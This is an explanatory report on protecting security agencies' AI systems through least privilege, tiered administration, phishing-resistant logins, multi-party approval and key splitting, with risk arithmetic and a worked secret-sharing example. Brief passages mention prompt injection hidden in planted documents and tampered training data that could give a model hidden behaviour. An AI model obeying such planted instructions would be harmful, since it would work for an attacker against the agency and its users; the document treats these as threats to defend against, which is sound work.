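# Protecting AI systems used by security agencies: access limits, multi-party approval and network defences

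## What security agencies' AI systems hold and who attacks them

Security agencies are government intelligence, defence and policing bodies that handle secret or sensitive data. Many now run AI systems that hold some of this data or can access it. Agencies have long had to protect secrets on computers from spies and disloyal staff. AI systems make this harder because one system reads across thousands of documents, answers questions about them in plain language and, increasingly, acts through its own accounts. Agencies protect these systems chiefly by limiting who has access, requiring more than one person to approve that access, and hardening the boundaries of their networks. Most of the public evidence on how well this works is American, and much of it predates the AI systems now in use.

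### How agencies use AI today

Much of the work given to AI is reading, because agencies collect far more data than their staff can look at. The cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for intercepted communications and cyber operations, expects AI to speed up sorting that now takes days or weeks, according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The office that runs America's spy satellites has the same motive for using AI. Its deputy head said it lacks the people to go through all its data, according to *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* (GovCIO Media & Research, August 2026).

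The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which had used AI to sort information, now also uses it to write. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024. Ellis plans to put an AI "coworker" inside the analysts' software to draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools, accounts and data to carry out tasks with limited supervision.

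The NSA's best-known AI project of 2026 involves Mythos, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. Mythos models are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic held the first one back from public release. In April, The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* relayed the first reports of the NSA's use, along with reports that Britain's intelligence services had access through the country's AI Security Institute. By August the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times and whose account is repeated in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by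 the NSA* summarises a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the agency to adapt the model, and notes that it is not publicly known whether they help with live operations.

In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models," but did not name the companies the agency was in talks with. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model on a company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. The choice matters for security because a company guards the model on its own service and may also hold the agency's questions, whereas an agency running its own copy must guard nearly everything itself. A White House directive of June 2026, as ExecutiveGov (2026) describes it, tells defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models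 to their staff quickly and to avoid relying on a single supplier, so they will probably have more models and suppliers to watch.

Military use is broader still. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. As of April it handled only unclassified work, The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* reported. In May the Pentagon made separate agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. The War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, published the list, which did not include Anthropic. By September officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic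 by October*. Less public information is available about police use. One example is a tool that an Army team built with FBI and Coast Guard staff for the 2026 football World Cup. The team leader said it cut the time needed to write an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

### Classification, clearance and need to know

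Governments classify secrets by the harm that disclosure would do. The United States has three main levels, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. Under American rules, disclosing top secret information would cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Britain's levels are official, secret and top secret. Computer networks are graded by the same levels. The Pentagon's Impact Level 6, one of the two environments in the May agreements, stores and processes information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

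A clearance is a government's decision, usually after a background investigation, that a person may see information up to a certain level. To see a particular file, the person must also have a need to know, meaning that their job requires that information. An analyst of North African shipping may hold a top secret clearance but have no need to know about an informant in Asia.

AI systems fit awkwardly into this scheme because a model trained on secret files might repeat their contents to anyone who asks. Many agencies' suppliers therefore keep the files outside the model and add a retrieval system, software that finds documents and passes them to the model to answer from. Brian Raymond, who heads one such supplier, told The News International that analysts can then retrieve only what their job function allows, which comes close to enforcing need to know in software. The same article quotes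 Emily Harding, a researcher at a Washington think tank, on the remaining dilemma: too much data creates a security threat, and too little makes the tool useless.

Even when every document is sorted correctly, an AI system can combine them to reveal something more sensitive. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the chip and software company Broadcom, gave MeriTalk a hypothetical example. A military AI system can read maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle to be ready in the next 60 days, and the system produces a list of weak points that no single document contained. Broadcom sells security products and Lee cited no real incident, but his reasoning is sound. Officials recognised the problem long before AI, and American rules already let them classify a compilation more highly than its parts.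 With an AI system, any user can produce such a compilation in seconds.

### An example system: the analyst's assistant

Agencies publish little about the design of their systems, so the examples here use an imagined one. Suppose an intelligence agency gives 2,000 analysts an assistant, similar to the CIA's planned AI coworkers, on a network that carries information classified up to secret. An analyst asks what has changed at a naval base since March. The retrieval system searches the agency's reports and sends passages the analyst is allowed to see to the model, which writes an answer. If the analyst wants more, an AI agent searches two other databases and saves a draft in the reporting system. A dozen administrators maintain the system.

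The assistant has six parts worth attacking:

- **Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever copies them can run the model.
- **Training data** is the text from which the model learned. Here it includes a set of old agency reports, which the agency used to adapt a commercial model to its own style.
- **The document store** holds the reports that the retrieval system searches.
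- **Prompts and logs** are the analysts' questions, and the records of who asked what and what the system did.
- **Administrator accounts** belong to privileged users, people who can configure a system or reach data beyond an ordinary user's rights.
- **Agent credentials** are the passwords and digital keys with which the AI agents open other databases.

An attacker can steal, tamper with or disable part of an AI system, and the damage depends on which part.

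| Part | Theft | Tampering | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The thief runs the model at will, hunts for its weaknesses and tries to extract secrets from the old reports | The model gives skewed answers, perhaps on one subject only | The assistant stops until the agency restores a clean copy |
| Training data | The old reports leak | The next version of the model learns falsehoods or hidden behaviour | The assistant still works, but the agency cannot retrain it |
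| Document store | Secrets leak in bulk | False reports turn up in answers as if they were genuine | The model has no current facts to answer from |
| Prompts and logs | An adversary learns what the agency is watching and what it does not know | An intruder erases the traces of a break-in | Nobody can check who did what |
| Administrator accounts | The thief can reach most of the other parts | The attacker creates new accounts or switches off the logs | Nobody can repair the system or shut it down |
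| Agent credentials | The thief opens every database that the agents can open | The attacker gives an agent wider rights than its task needs | The agents' tasks stall, while simple questions still work |

The harm from a theft of weights depends on the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, so a copy would be valuable to a rival state. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a thief who steals one from the agency gains only what the agency added. In the assistant's case, that is the traces of old secret reports, and losing those may harm the agency more than losing a private model's weights.

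Prompts and logs can be sensitive even when a system holds nothing classified. In November 2026 American officials disclosed that intruders had entered an unclassified system that the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency use to analyse public and commercial material. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress argued in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) that a person who can see what analysts search for gets a good view of American priorities and blind spots. *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (Defence24, 2026) lists search histories, saved queries and analysts' notes as likely to reveal these, but cautions that nobody has confirmed that the intruders saw any. Analysts' questions on the assistant's secret network would be more revealing, because analysts there can mention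 what they already know from secret sources.

Tampering with documents worries police in particular. The FBI's National Crime Information Center holds warrants, criminal histories and missing-person records for forces across the United States. After reports of a break-in there in November, a former FBI official feared for the accuracy of the information that officers rely on (Stanciuc, 2026, *FBI investigates NCIC crime database breach as USDA farm payments hit*). No public report shows that the intruders changed a record. The harm from a false report in the assistant could be harder to notice, because an analyst may read the model's summary and never open the source. Planted text can also contain a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material a model reads that makes the model do what an attacker wants.

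Security agencies can lose service without being attacked. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the NSA's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days in November after technicians patched a common programming language. The agency told most staff to stay away, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued*, though it said its critical capabilities kept working. The patch closed flaws that researchers had exploited with the help of AI tools, so not installing it was also risky. A supplier or a government can also cut off access to a model without touching the network, which is how parts of the NSA briefly lost access to Mythos 5.

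Agent credentials are the newest of the six parts. Since April 2026, Army Cyber Command has been building what its commander calls an "agent workforce", with agents assigned to secure, defend or attack networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him as saying that a human still checks all the work, while the command decides week by week what the agents may do alone. For each task it takes over, an agent needs an account with permission to do it, and anyone who steals the credentials can use that account too.

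### Three attackers

An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it or lets others misuse it. In the example, an analyst might ask the assistant for far more than the job requires and take the answers out of the agency, while an administrator could copy the whole document store. A supplier's engineer who works inside the building can also be an insider, with the same opportunities as agency staff. Insiders do not have to be spies. MeriTalk recounts how personnel staff at a hotel company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app gained an AI feature.

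The outsider has no authorised access and gets in with stolen credentials or through a software flaw. AI has made this attacker faster. The hackers who breached the spy agencies' system in November are believed to have used Artex, a free AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Early signs pointed to China, but investigators did not know who was responsible. Eleven days before the news broke, the FBI had warned of attackers who used Artex to go from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026). The assistant would be harder for an outsider to reach, because its network does not have to be open to the internet to do its job, as the spy agencies' system did. A breach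 would still be possible, since Mythos found flaws in classified American systems during a government test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

The third attacker comes in through a supplier whose systems have been breached. The assistant depends on a model developer, a cloud provider, the maker of the retrieval software and perhaps a maintenance contractor. In September 2026 a criminal group, ShinyHunters, broke into the FBI's recruitment website and allegedly took data on every FBI employee, according to *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026). The FBI blamed an unnamed contractor for the lapse, according to Business Today's *FBI crime database suffers hacking incident in second major intrusion this year*. A breach at one supplier can also expose many customers.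 The FBI's Artex warning cited the compromise of a single cloud backup service that exposed more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, IBTimes UK reported.

A single attack can involve more than one of these attackers. A criminal who steals staff records from a contractor can use them to pick an administrator to deceive or bribe. If the criminal gets that administrator's password, the logs will record the criminal's actions as those of an authorised user.

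## Limiting the number of people with access

Anyone who can open a secret system might misuse it or have their account stolen. Agencies therefore try to limit how many people have access and what each of them can do. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025), presents least privilege as a defence against both insiders and stolen accounts, because in either case the damage is limited to what the account is permitted to do. The standards cover public bodies in general.

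### From a list of accounts to regular reviews

To limit access to the imagined assistant, the agency begins by listing every account that can log in to any part of it. The list will include accounts for the 2,000 analysts, the dozen administrators, the supplier's engineers, the AI agents and the background programs that copy files overnight, and perhaps a forgotten test account. New Zealand's NCSC grades public bodies on four levels and asks for a central register of accounts only at the third, one above the required minimum. That seems late, because an agency cannot close an account it does not know about.

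Next, the agency assigns access rights to roles instead of individuals. An analyst's role might allow searching and drafting, and a maintainer's might allow restarting the model. Job titles are a poor guide to which roles are dangerous. Britain's welfare ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), grades accounts by the harm their misuse could do. DWP's *Privileged Users Security policy*, updated in June 2026, treats an account as privileged if it can change an AI system's training data, model weights or the software that runs the model. A data scientist who retrains the assistant would therefore face the same controls as a network administrator. DWP is not a security agency, but it publishes its rules in more detail than spy agencies do. Since 2025, British police forces have had a common standard for such accounts, the Police Digital Service's *NCSP Privileged Access Management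 standard v1.1*.

The agency then removes the rights that no role needs. Most of these built up innocently, for example when an analyst moved from the Africa desk to the Asia desk, gained access to the new files and kept access to the old ones. New Zealand's NCSC says privileges are often "given but never revoked". DWP wants rights removed automatically when someone changes job or leaves, and it disables privileged accounts that are inactive or have no clear owner.

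Some of the remaining rights are needed only occasionally. For these, agencies can use just-in-time access, which Britain's Cabinet Office describes as an on-demand, time-limited privileged role. An administrator who has to repair the document store requests the right to do so and names the task. Once the request is approved, the system grants the right for, say, two hours and then withdraws it. If the assistant's twelve administrators each need their powers for four hours a week, permanent rights would give them a combined 2,016 hours of privileged access a week. Just-in-time access would cut that to 48. An outsider who steals an administrator's password at a random moment will probably gain little access. The measure does less to stop an insider, who can wait for a real repair job or invent a plausible one.

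The final step is to review who holds which access rights. DWP's technical standard provides for an annual review, and New Zealand's NCSC also wants agencies to regularly review what privileged users have done. Logs can show which rights nobody has used for a year, and these are good candidates for removal. A manager who does not understand what a right is for will probably renew it to avoid breaking something.

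### Protecting the administrators' accounts

Administrator accounts need stronger protection than analyst accounts because they can be used to change everyone else's. Tiered administration sorts administrator accounts by how much of the organisation each could damage. DWP uses four tiers, which would apply to the assistant roughly as follows.

| Tier | What it controls at DWP | Equivalent in the assistant |
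|---|---|---|
| 0 | The systems that establish who every user is, or critical national infrastructure | The directory that checks every login |
| 1 | Critical data, applications and cloud services | The document store and the model |
| 2 | Particular support applications or web servers | A server that collects analysts' feedback |
| 3 | Narrow tasks with limited effect | A help desk that resets analysts' passwords |

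The tiers work only if nobody can use access to one tier to gain access to a higher one. DWP therefore forbids lower-tier staff to reset the credentials of higher-tier accounts. A help-desk worker who could reset a tier 0 administrator's password could log in as that administrator and gain tier 0 access.

Attackers can also gain higher levels of access through the computers that administrators use. When someone logs in to a machine, it may keep a usable copy of the login secret in memory, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy it, which is called credential dumping. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* lists this among the attacks that least privilege protects against. A tier 0 administrator should therefore never use the tier 0 account to log in to an ordinary office computer.

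Some organisations therefore give administrators a separate workstation, a locked-down computer without email or web browsing, where most infections start. DWP requires one for all work in tiers 0 and 1, while staff in tiers 2 and 3 connect through a guarded intermediary server instead. According to Microsoft, Australia also includes secure administrator workstations in the Essential Eight, its government's list of basic cyber defences, at maturity levels 2 and 3. The American government's catalogue of controls also requires administrators to use an ordinary account for non-administrative work, as set out in *Access Control* from FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies.

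The login is the other weak point. Many organisations ask for a password and a code from a phone, but a fake login page can collect both and pass them to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods prevent this with a secret key that never leaves the user's device. The real site sends the device a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the address of the site it is connected to. If the user is on a fake page, the signed data contains the wrong address, so the real site rejects it even if the user hasn't noticed that the page is fake.

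An attacker may then try to talk the help desk into replacing the key. DWP bans recovery questions about memorable dates or pets' names, and it requires staff to confirm critical phone or video requests through a separate channel, because AI can fake a voice or a face. Despite this risk, it also accepts a video check with a line manager to recover a privileged account. Login methods don't stop insiders, who use their own accounts.

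### How risk grows with the number of people

A simple formula shows why numbers matter. Suppose each person with access has the same probability, p, of misusing it in a year, and that nobody's conduct affects anyone else's. One person behaves with probability 1 − p, and all n people behave with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them misuses access is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

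With an illustrative value of p = 0.001, the chance is about 63% for 1,000 people, 9.5% for 100 and 1% for 10. The risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so ten people over ten years carry the same 9.5% risk as 100 people over one year. The political scientist Scott Sagan likewise says in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017) that insider attacks are unlikely on any given day but likely over time.

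Nobody knows the true value of p. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses the same expression in a model of how long large groups can keep a secret, and estimates p from three scandals that insiders exposed. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million per person per year, comes from the NSA's mass surveillance programme PRISM, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The highest, about 2.5 in 10,000, comes from faulty forensic work at the FBI. These bounds are rough, because Grimes assumed all 30,000 NSA staff knew of PRISM, which lowers the estimate, and studied only secrets that got out, which raises it. He also measured exposure, mostly by whistleblowers, so his data would not include a spy who sells files quietly.

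| People with access | p = 0.001 (illustrative) | p = 0.000245 (Grimes, FBI) | p = 0.00000409 (Grimes, NSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.24% | 0.004% |

Risk falls in every column as fewer people have access, and when p is small, cutting the number of people tenfold cuts the risk almost tenfold. The absolute reduction varies greatly with p. At Grimes's lowest value of p, an agency that cut access from 1,000 people to 100 would prevent about one incident every 270 years.

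The formula also assumes that people act independently, and they often do not. Colleagues share a bad manager, a pay freeze or a political grievance, and one may recruit another. Suppose that nobody misuses access in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year morale collapses and p rises to 0.01. The average is still 0.001, but the yearly chance of at least one incident among 1,000 people is now only about 10%. Cutting the group to 100 lowers it to about 6%, a much smaller reduction than the fall from 63% to 9.5% when people act independently. The cut still removes nine tenths of the expected misuse, because in the bad year about ten people in the larger group would misuse their access, compared with about one in the smaller group.

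Some people are also riskier than others. If ten of the 1,000 people each had a 5% chance of misusing access and the other 990 each had a 0.05% chance, the total risk would be close to the original 63%. Cutting the number to 100 would reduce the risk only to 43% if all ten risky people kept their access, but to 5% if none of them did. The agency cannot know who the ten are, but it can examine 100 people more closely than 1,000.

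How an agency changes the number of people with access can also change p. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites might make the sites less secure. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that more guards make a traitor among them more likely, and added that rushed hiring can weaken background checks. He also warned that longer hours tire guards and lower morale. An agency that gives ten administrators the work of fifty runs the same risk of fatigue and low morale, and may leave the remaining insiders angrier.

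### Fewer accounts for an outsider to steal

An outsider needs only one working account, so each account the agency closes leaves one fewer to steal. The same formula applies if p is the yearly chance that someone steals a given account. The assumption of independence is even worse here, because one phishing campaign or software flaw can hit hundreds of accounts on the same day. Forgotten accounts, such as old test accounts, matter most because nobody is watching them, whereas an analyst may notice the next day if an intruder used their account overnight.

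Insurance records are one way to measure whether cutting privileges prevents breaches. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with American cyber claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. Companies that did not use software to manage administrator rights on staff computers were 2.92 times as likely to have a claim or notice as those that did. Only one control, automatically enforcing secure settings, had a higher ratio, at 5.58. Just 35% of the companies used software to manage administrator rights.

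This correlation is unreliable, because Marsh McLennan relied on companies' descriptions of their own defences and analysed each control without allowing for the others. A company that manages administrator rights carefully probably does much else well. Marsh McLennan also found that companies that required a second login factor for administrators were slightly more likely to have an incident than those that did not, with a ratio of 0.85. A second factor can hardly cause breaches, so other differences between the companies must be affecting the figures, and they could be inflating the 2.92 as well. Companies that required a second factor for remote logins, administrators and their most sensitive data were 1.44 times less likely to have an incident than companies that did not.

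Later results are weaker for privilege management. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) does not include managing privileged access among the five most effective types of control. The two rankings may not conflict, since the earlier figure came from a single question and the later list ranks whole categories. Marsh also found that companies using phishing-resistant login were 9% less likely to have a breach than those using other kinds of multifactor login. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) explains that almost every company had some form of multifactor login by then, so merely having it was a poor indicator of a company's risk.

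None of this evidence measures the threat a security agency fears most, which is a foreign service secretly copying its files. The data covers businesses that bought insurance, and many of their claims will have followed attacks by criminals who wanted money and made themselves known. A foreign service tries to leave no sign, so its victim files no claim. The 2.92 figure also concerns rights on staff computers, such as whether an employee can install software, not permission to read a document store. It is decent evidence that unnecessary rights help outside attackers, but it provides very little evidence about insiders.

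### Need to know and need to share

Limiting access can keep information from people who need it. The best-known account of this problem comes from the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001. In January 2000 the NSA held information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, who became one of the hijackers. Other agencies could have had it on request, but nobody asked. In other cases, information went out through a restricted channel that didn't reach the people who needed it, or someone asked for it and the rules forbade sharing.

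The Commission blamed the need-to-know rule itself. The rule depends on an agency knowing in advance who will need a piece of information, which is often impossible when nobody yet knows what the plot is. It also rests on the assumption that leaks do more harm than failures to connect related information. Officials had every reason to act as if that were true, because the system punished them for disclosing too much but never for sharing too little. The Commission wanted to replace "need to know" with a culture of "need to share".

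Twelve years after the attacks, Snowden's leaks strengthened the case for limiting access. A review group appointed by President Obama recommended giving systems administrators access to the machines but not to most of the information on them. Wittes (2014), in *Assessing the Review Group Recommendations*, supported the idea and thought that need-to-share had gone too far. This answers much of the Commission's objection. Administrators aren't expected to spot hijackers, so an agency can stop them from reading reports without hiding any from analysts. The NSA also set out to cut its number of privileged users after the leaks.

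The answer does not cover analysts, though, and they leak too. Wittes's other example was Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who had access to hundreds of thousands of State Department cables. For such cases the review group proposed "work-related access", under which people get what their role requires but not whatever interests them. Someone would still have to decide beforehand what each role requires, and the Commission's complaint was that nobody can do this.

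The Commission's own design deals with this better. Agencies would separate each report's content from the secret sources and methods behind it, and let many people see the content. Anyone who needed more could ask for it under set rules, and the system would record each request. Access would depend on the data rather than on which network a person could enter. An analyst using the assistant could then find that a relevant report exists without learning which informant supplied it. Report writers would have more work, and a determined insider could still collect a great many of the shareable versions.

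The two camps agree that agencies classify too much. The Commission thought that security rules encouraged this, and Wittes argued that it is also why so many people need clearances. If an agency stopped treating harmless material as secret, fewer people would need access to its secret systems, and nobody would lose information they need.

### When one administrator can reach everything

Cutting the number of administrators may reduce the risk less than the formula suggests, because the formula includes the number of people but not what each of them can reach. With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is 86.6% for the assistant's 2,000 analysts and twelve administrators. If the agency dismisses eight of the administrators, the chance falls to 86.5%. The cut is worthwhile only because an administrator can do far more harm than an analyst. But if each of the four remaining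 administrators can copy the whole document store, the worst possible theft is as bad as before.

The agency has to divide powers among staff as well as reduce the number of people who hold them. One administrator can run the servers that store the encrypted reports, while another manages the decryption keys and has no access to the servers. A third can read the logs but not alter them. RAND, an American research organisation, includes a similar division in its basic controls for AI systems, which restrict who may start or change a model's training.

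Access to model weights is easier to restrict than one might expect. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect them, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, notes that most people who use the weights never need to read them in full. An analyst needs answers from the model, and a maintainer may need to restart or test it, but software can allow this without letting either of them copy the file. The model's design is harder to protect because many engineers have to know it and it is small enough for one of them to memorise. RAND was writing about AI companies, but the same would hold for an agency that runs its own copy of a model.

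Even when powers are divided, whoever controls the directory that checks every login can usually create an account, give it both the server role and the key role, and use it. Just-in-time access does not help if the same person can approve the request. Agencies also keep emergency accounts for when the normal login system fails, and these have to bypass some of the usual checks. Having fewer staff can make this worse. Bunn pointed out that a small guard force may not have enough people to keep two of them present at every critical task, and an agency with one administrator on the night shift has the same problem.

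## Requiring more than one person to approve access

Even if an agency limits itself to a few administrators, each may still be able to copy the model or open secret files alone. Multi-party approval prevents this by requiring two or more authorised people to agree before an action goes ahead. Two-person control is a form of multi-party approval that requires exactly two people and is often used for entering a room or using a key.

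The American armed forces apply two-person control to nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. The most sensitive cipher keys get similar protection, called two-person integrity. Some rooms that hold these keys are no-lone zones, where two cleared people must stay within sight of each other whenever anyone is inside.

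The American standards agency NIST includes dual authorisation for computer systems in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The control, which myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces, requires two authorised people to approve privileged commands or other actions, and each organisation decides which ones. NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems leave it out, so an agency has to add it deliberately. The control is based on the assumption that two people are much less likely to conspire than one is to act alone. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* states this principle explicitly.

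### One request from start to finish

Suppose the agency buys new servers for its assistant and an administrator has to copy the model weights to them. Under just-in-time access, the administrator has no standing permission to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) likewise describes a system for AI companies in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs to use one asks a coworker for temporary access and gives a business reason.

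The administrator logs in with a physical security key and fills in a request that names the file, the server it will go to, the reason for the copy and the time needed. The second person can then check, for example, whether the work order calls for copying that file to that server before four o'clock. A request for "access to the model server" would be much harder to check because it could cover almost anything.

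The software then picks an approver from a pool of qualified staff. Administrators who could choose would tend to send the request to a friend, or to whoever asks the fewest questions. The approver finds the work order, confirms that the new server belongs to the agency and perhaps telephones the team that ordered it. To agree, the approver signs the request with a second security key. The signature covers the exact text of the request, so if someone changes the destination afterwards, the signature won't match and the system will refuse the copy.

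Once the system has a valid signature, it issues a temporary credential that works for that file and destination for two hours. In a more cautious design, the software makes the copy itself, so neither person handles the weights. Either way, the system records the request, both identities, the reason and each command, and sends the record to a log that neither person can alter. According to Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, the American catalogue has a separate control for audit logs, which requires two people to approve moving or deleting records.

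After the credential expires, a third person can compare how it was used with the original request. Expiry doesn't delete copies that have already been made, so nearly all the protection for model weights has to come before access is granted.

A request to open a restricted document store goes through the same approval process but is harder to assess. An administrator repairing the search index may have to open some reports to test it, and nobody can say beforehand which ones. The approver can only agree to the repair and its time limit. The agency then has to rely on the log, or on a second person watching the session, to detect whether the administrator reads files unrelated to the fault.

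### Rooms, software and cryptography

The simplest way to enforce the rule is to put two combination locks on a vault and let nobody know both combinations. American missile crews work on the same principle. Two officers turn their launch keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A hacker abroad can't open a vault, and the two people inside can see what the other is doing. But a locked room protects only what someone must enter the room to reach. Two locks on the server room won't stop an administrator who can copy the assistant's weights over the network from an office upstairs.

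Software enforces the two-person rule remotely. It costs little per request, keeps records automatically and can cover thousands of different actions. However, it only checks that two accounts approved a request, and one person could be using both. Whoever administers the software may also be able to change the rule or switch it off.

Cryptography can prevent an administrator from granting access alone. The agency encrypts the stored weights and splits the decryption key among several people, so that no one person has a usable key. *How to Share a Secret*, a 1979 paper by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, describes a way to split the key based on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. This method is better than cutting the key in half, which would reveal half of it to each holder and make the whole key unrecoverable if either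 half were lost.

Take a secret number, 7, and three people, any two of whom should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme chooses a random slope, here 5, and calculates

f(x) = 7 + 5x modulo 11

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The first person's share is 1, the remainder from f(1) = 12. The second person's share is 6, from f(2) = 17, and the third person's is 0, from f(3) = 22. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0.

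If the first two people meet, the line rises from 1 to 6 in one step, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from the first share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The second and third people find a change of 0 − 6 = −6, which is also 5 modulo 11, and going back two steps from 6 gives 6 − 10 = −4, or 7 again. The first and third people find a change of 0 − 1 = −1 over two steps, so they have to divide by 2 to get the slope. Modulo 11, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, since 2 × 6 = 12 leaves 1. Their slope is −1 × 6 = −6, or 5, and they recover 7 as well.

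One person alone learns nothing about the secret. Someone with only the first share knows that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 1, and if it were 3, the slope would be 9. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 matches exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely to be chosen, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than another. Real systems replace 11 with an enormous prime number, which leaves too many possible secrets to guess. To require three people instead of two, the scheme replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

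Splitting a key is mathematically sound, but it protects the key only while the key is in pieces. Whoever split the key knew all of it, and when two people combine their shares, the computer they use holds the whole key and can keep a copy. Threshold cryptography avoids the second problem by having each holder's device do part of the decryption, so the key is never reassembled. Neither method protects the weights while the model is running, because the computer must have them in usable form to answer questions. A split key therefore suits backup copies better than the copy that 2,000 analysts use all day.

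### When an approver is missing

Splitting a key also creates a new way to lose it. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to throw out its leadership election because one of three trustees had permanently lost their part of the key, and the system needed all three parts to decrypt the result. The association reran the election with a rule that any two trustees could decrypt it.

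Letting any two of three holders approve a request causes fewer delays than requiring two specific people. Suppose each holder is independently available 90% of the time. Two specific people are both available 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so nearly one request in five has to wait. With three holders, all three are available 72.9% of the time and exactly two are available 24.3% of the time, so at least two are available 97.2% of the time.

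The extra holder makes collusion a little easier, because there are now three pairs who could conspire instead of one. If each holder independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious, the figures look like this:

| Approvals needed | Request can go ahead | Chance that enough holders are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | About 3 in 1,000,000 |
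| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | About 1 in 100,000,000 |

Requiring two of three holders to approve seems a good choice, since delays fall by about 85% and the risk of collusion stays tiny. Three of five lowers both further, but each request takes up three people's time and the agency needs five people with the right skills. These figures are optimistic for every arrangement because absences tend to coincide. Holders may take leave in the same week of August, and a network failure can cut all of them off at once.

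### How much a second person reduces the risk

The case for approval looks strongest when many people could make a dangerous request. If 100 people each have a 0.1% chance of misusing their access in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 9.5%, by the usual formula for exposure. If misuse needs two malicious people, the relevant chance is that at least two of the 100 are malicious. This is what remains after subtracting the chance that none is and the chance that exactly one is:

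1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1)

If each of 100 people independently has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, there is a 90.48% chance that none are and a 9.06% chance that exactly one is. The chance that two or more are malicious is therefore 0.46%, so requiring a second person's approval cuts the risk to about a twentieth of the original 9.52%. The real risk may be lower still, because two malicious people would have to find each other. If the software picks the approver at random from the other 99 people, a malicious requester with one accomplice has about a 1% chance of getting that accomplice on any one request.

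But people who turn against an agency may do so at the same time. If all the misuse falls in one bad year out of ten, when each person's chance of being malicious rises to 1%, the chance of having at least two malicious people averages 2.6% a year, more than five times the figure for people who act independently. Multi-party approval still helps, but it gives less protection in the bad year, when misuse is most likely.

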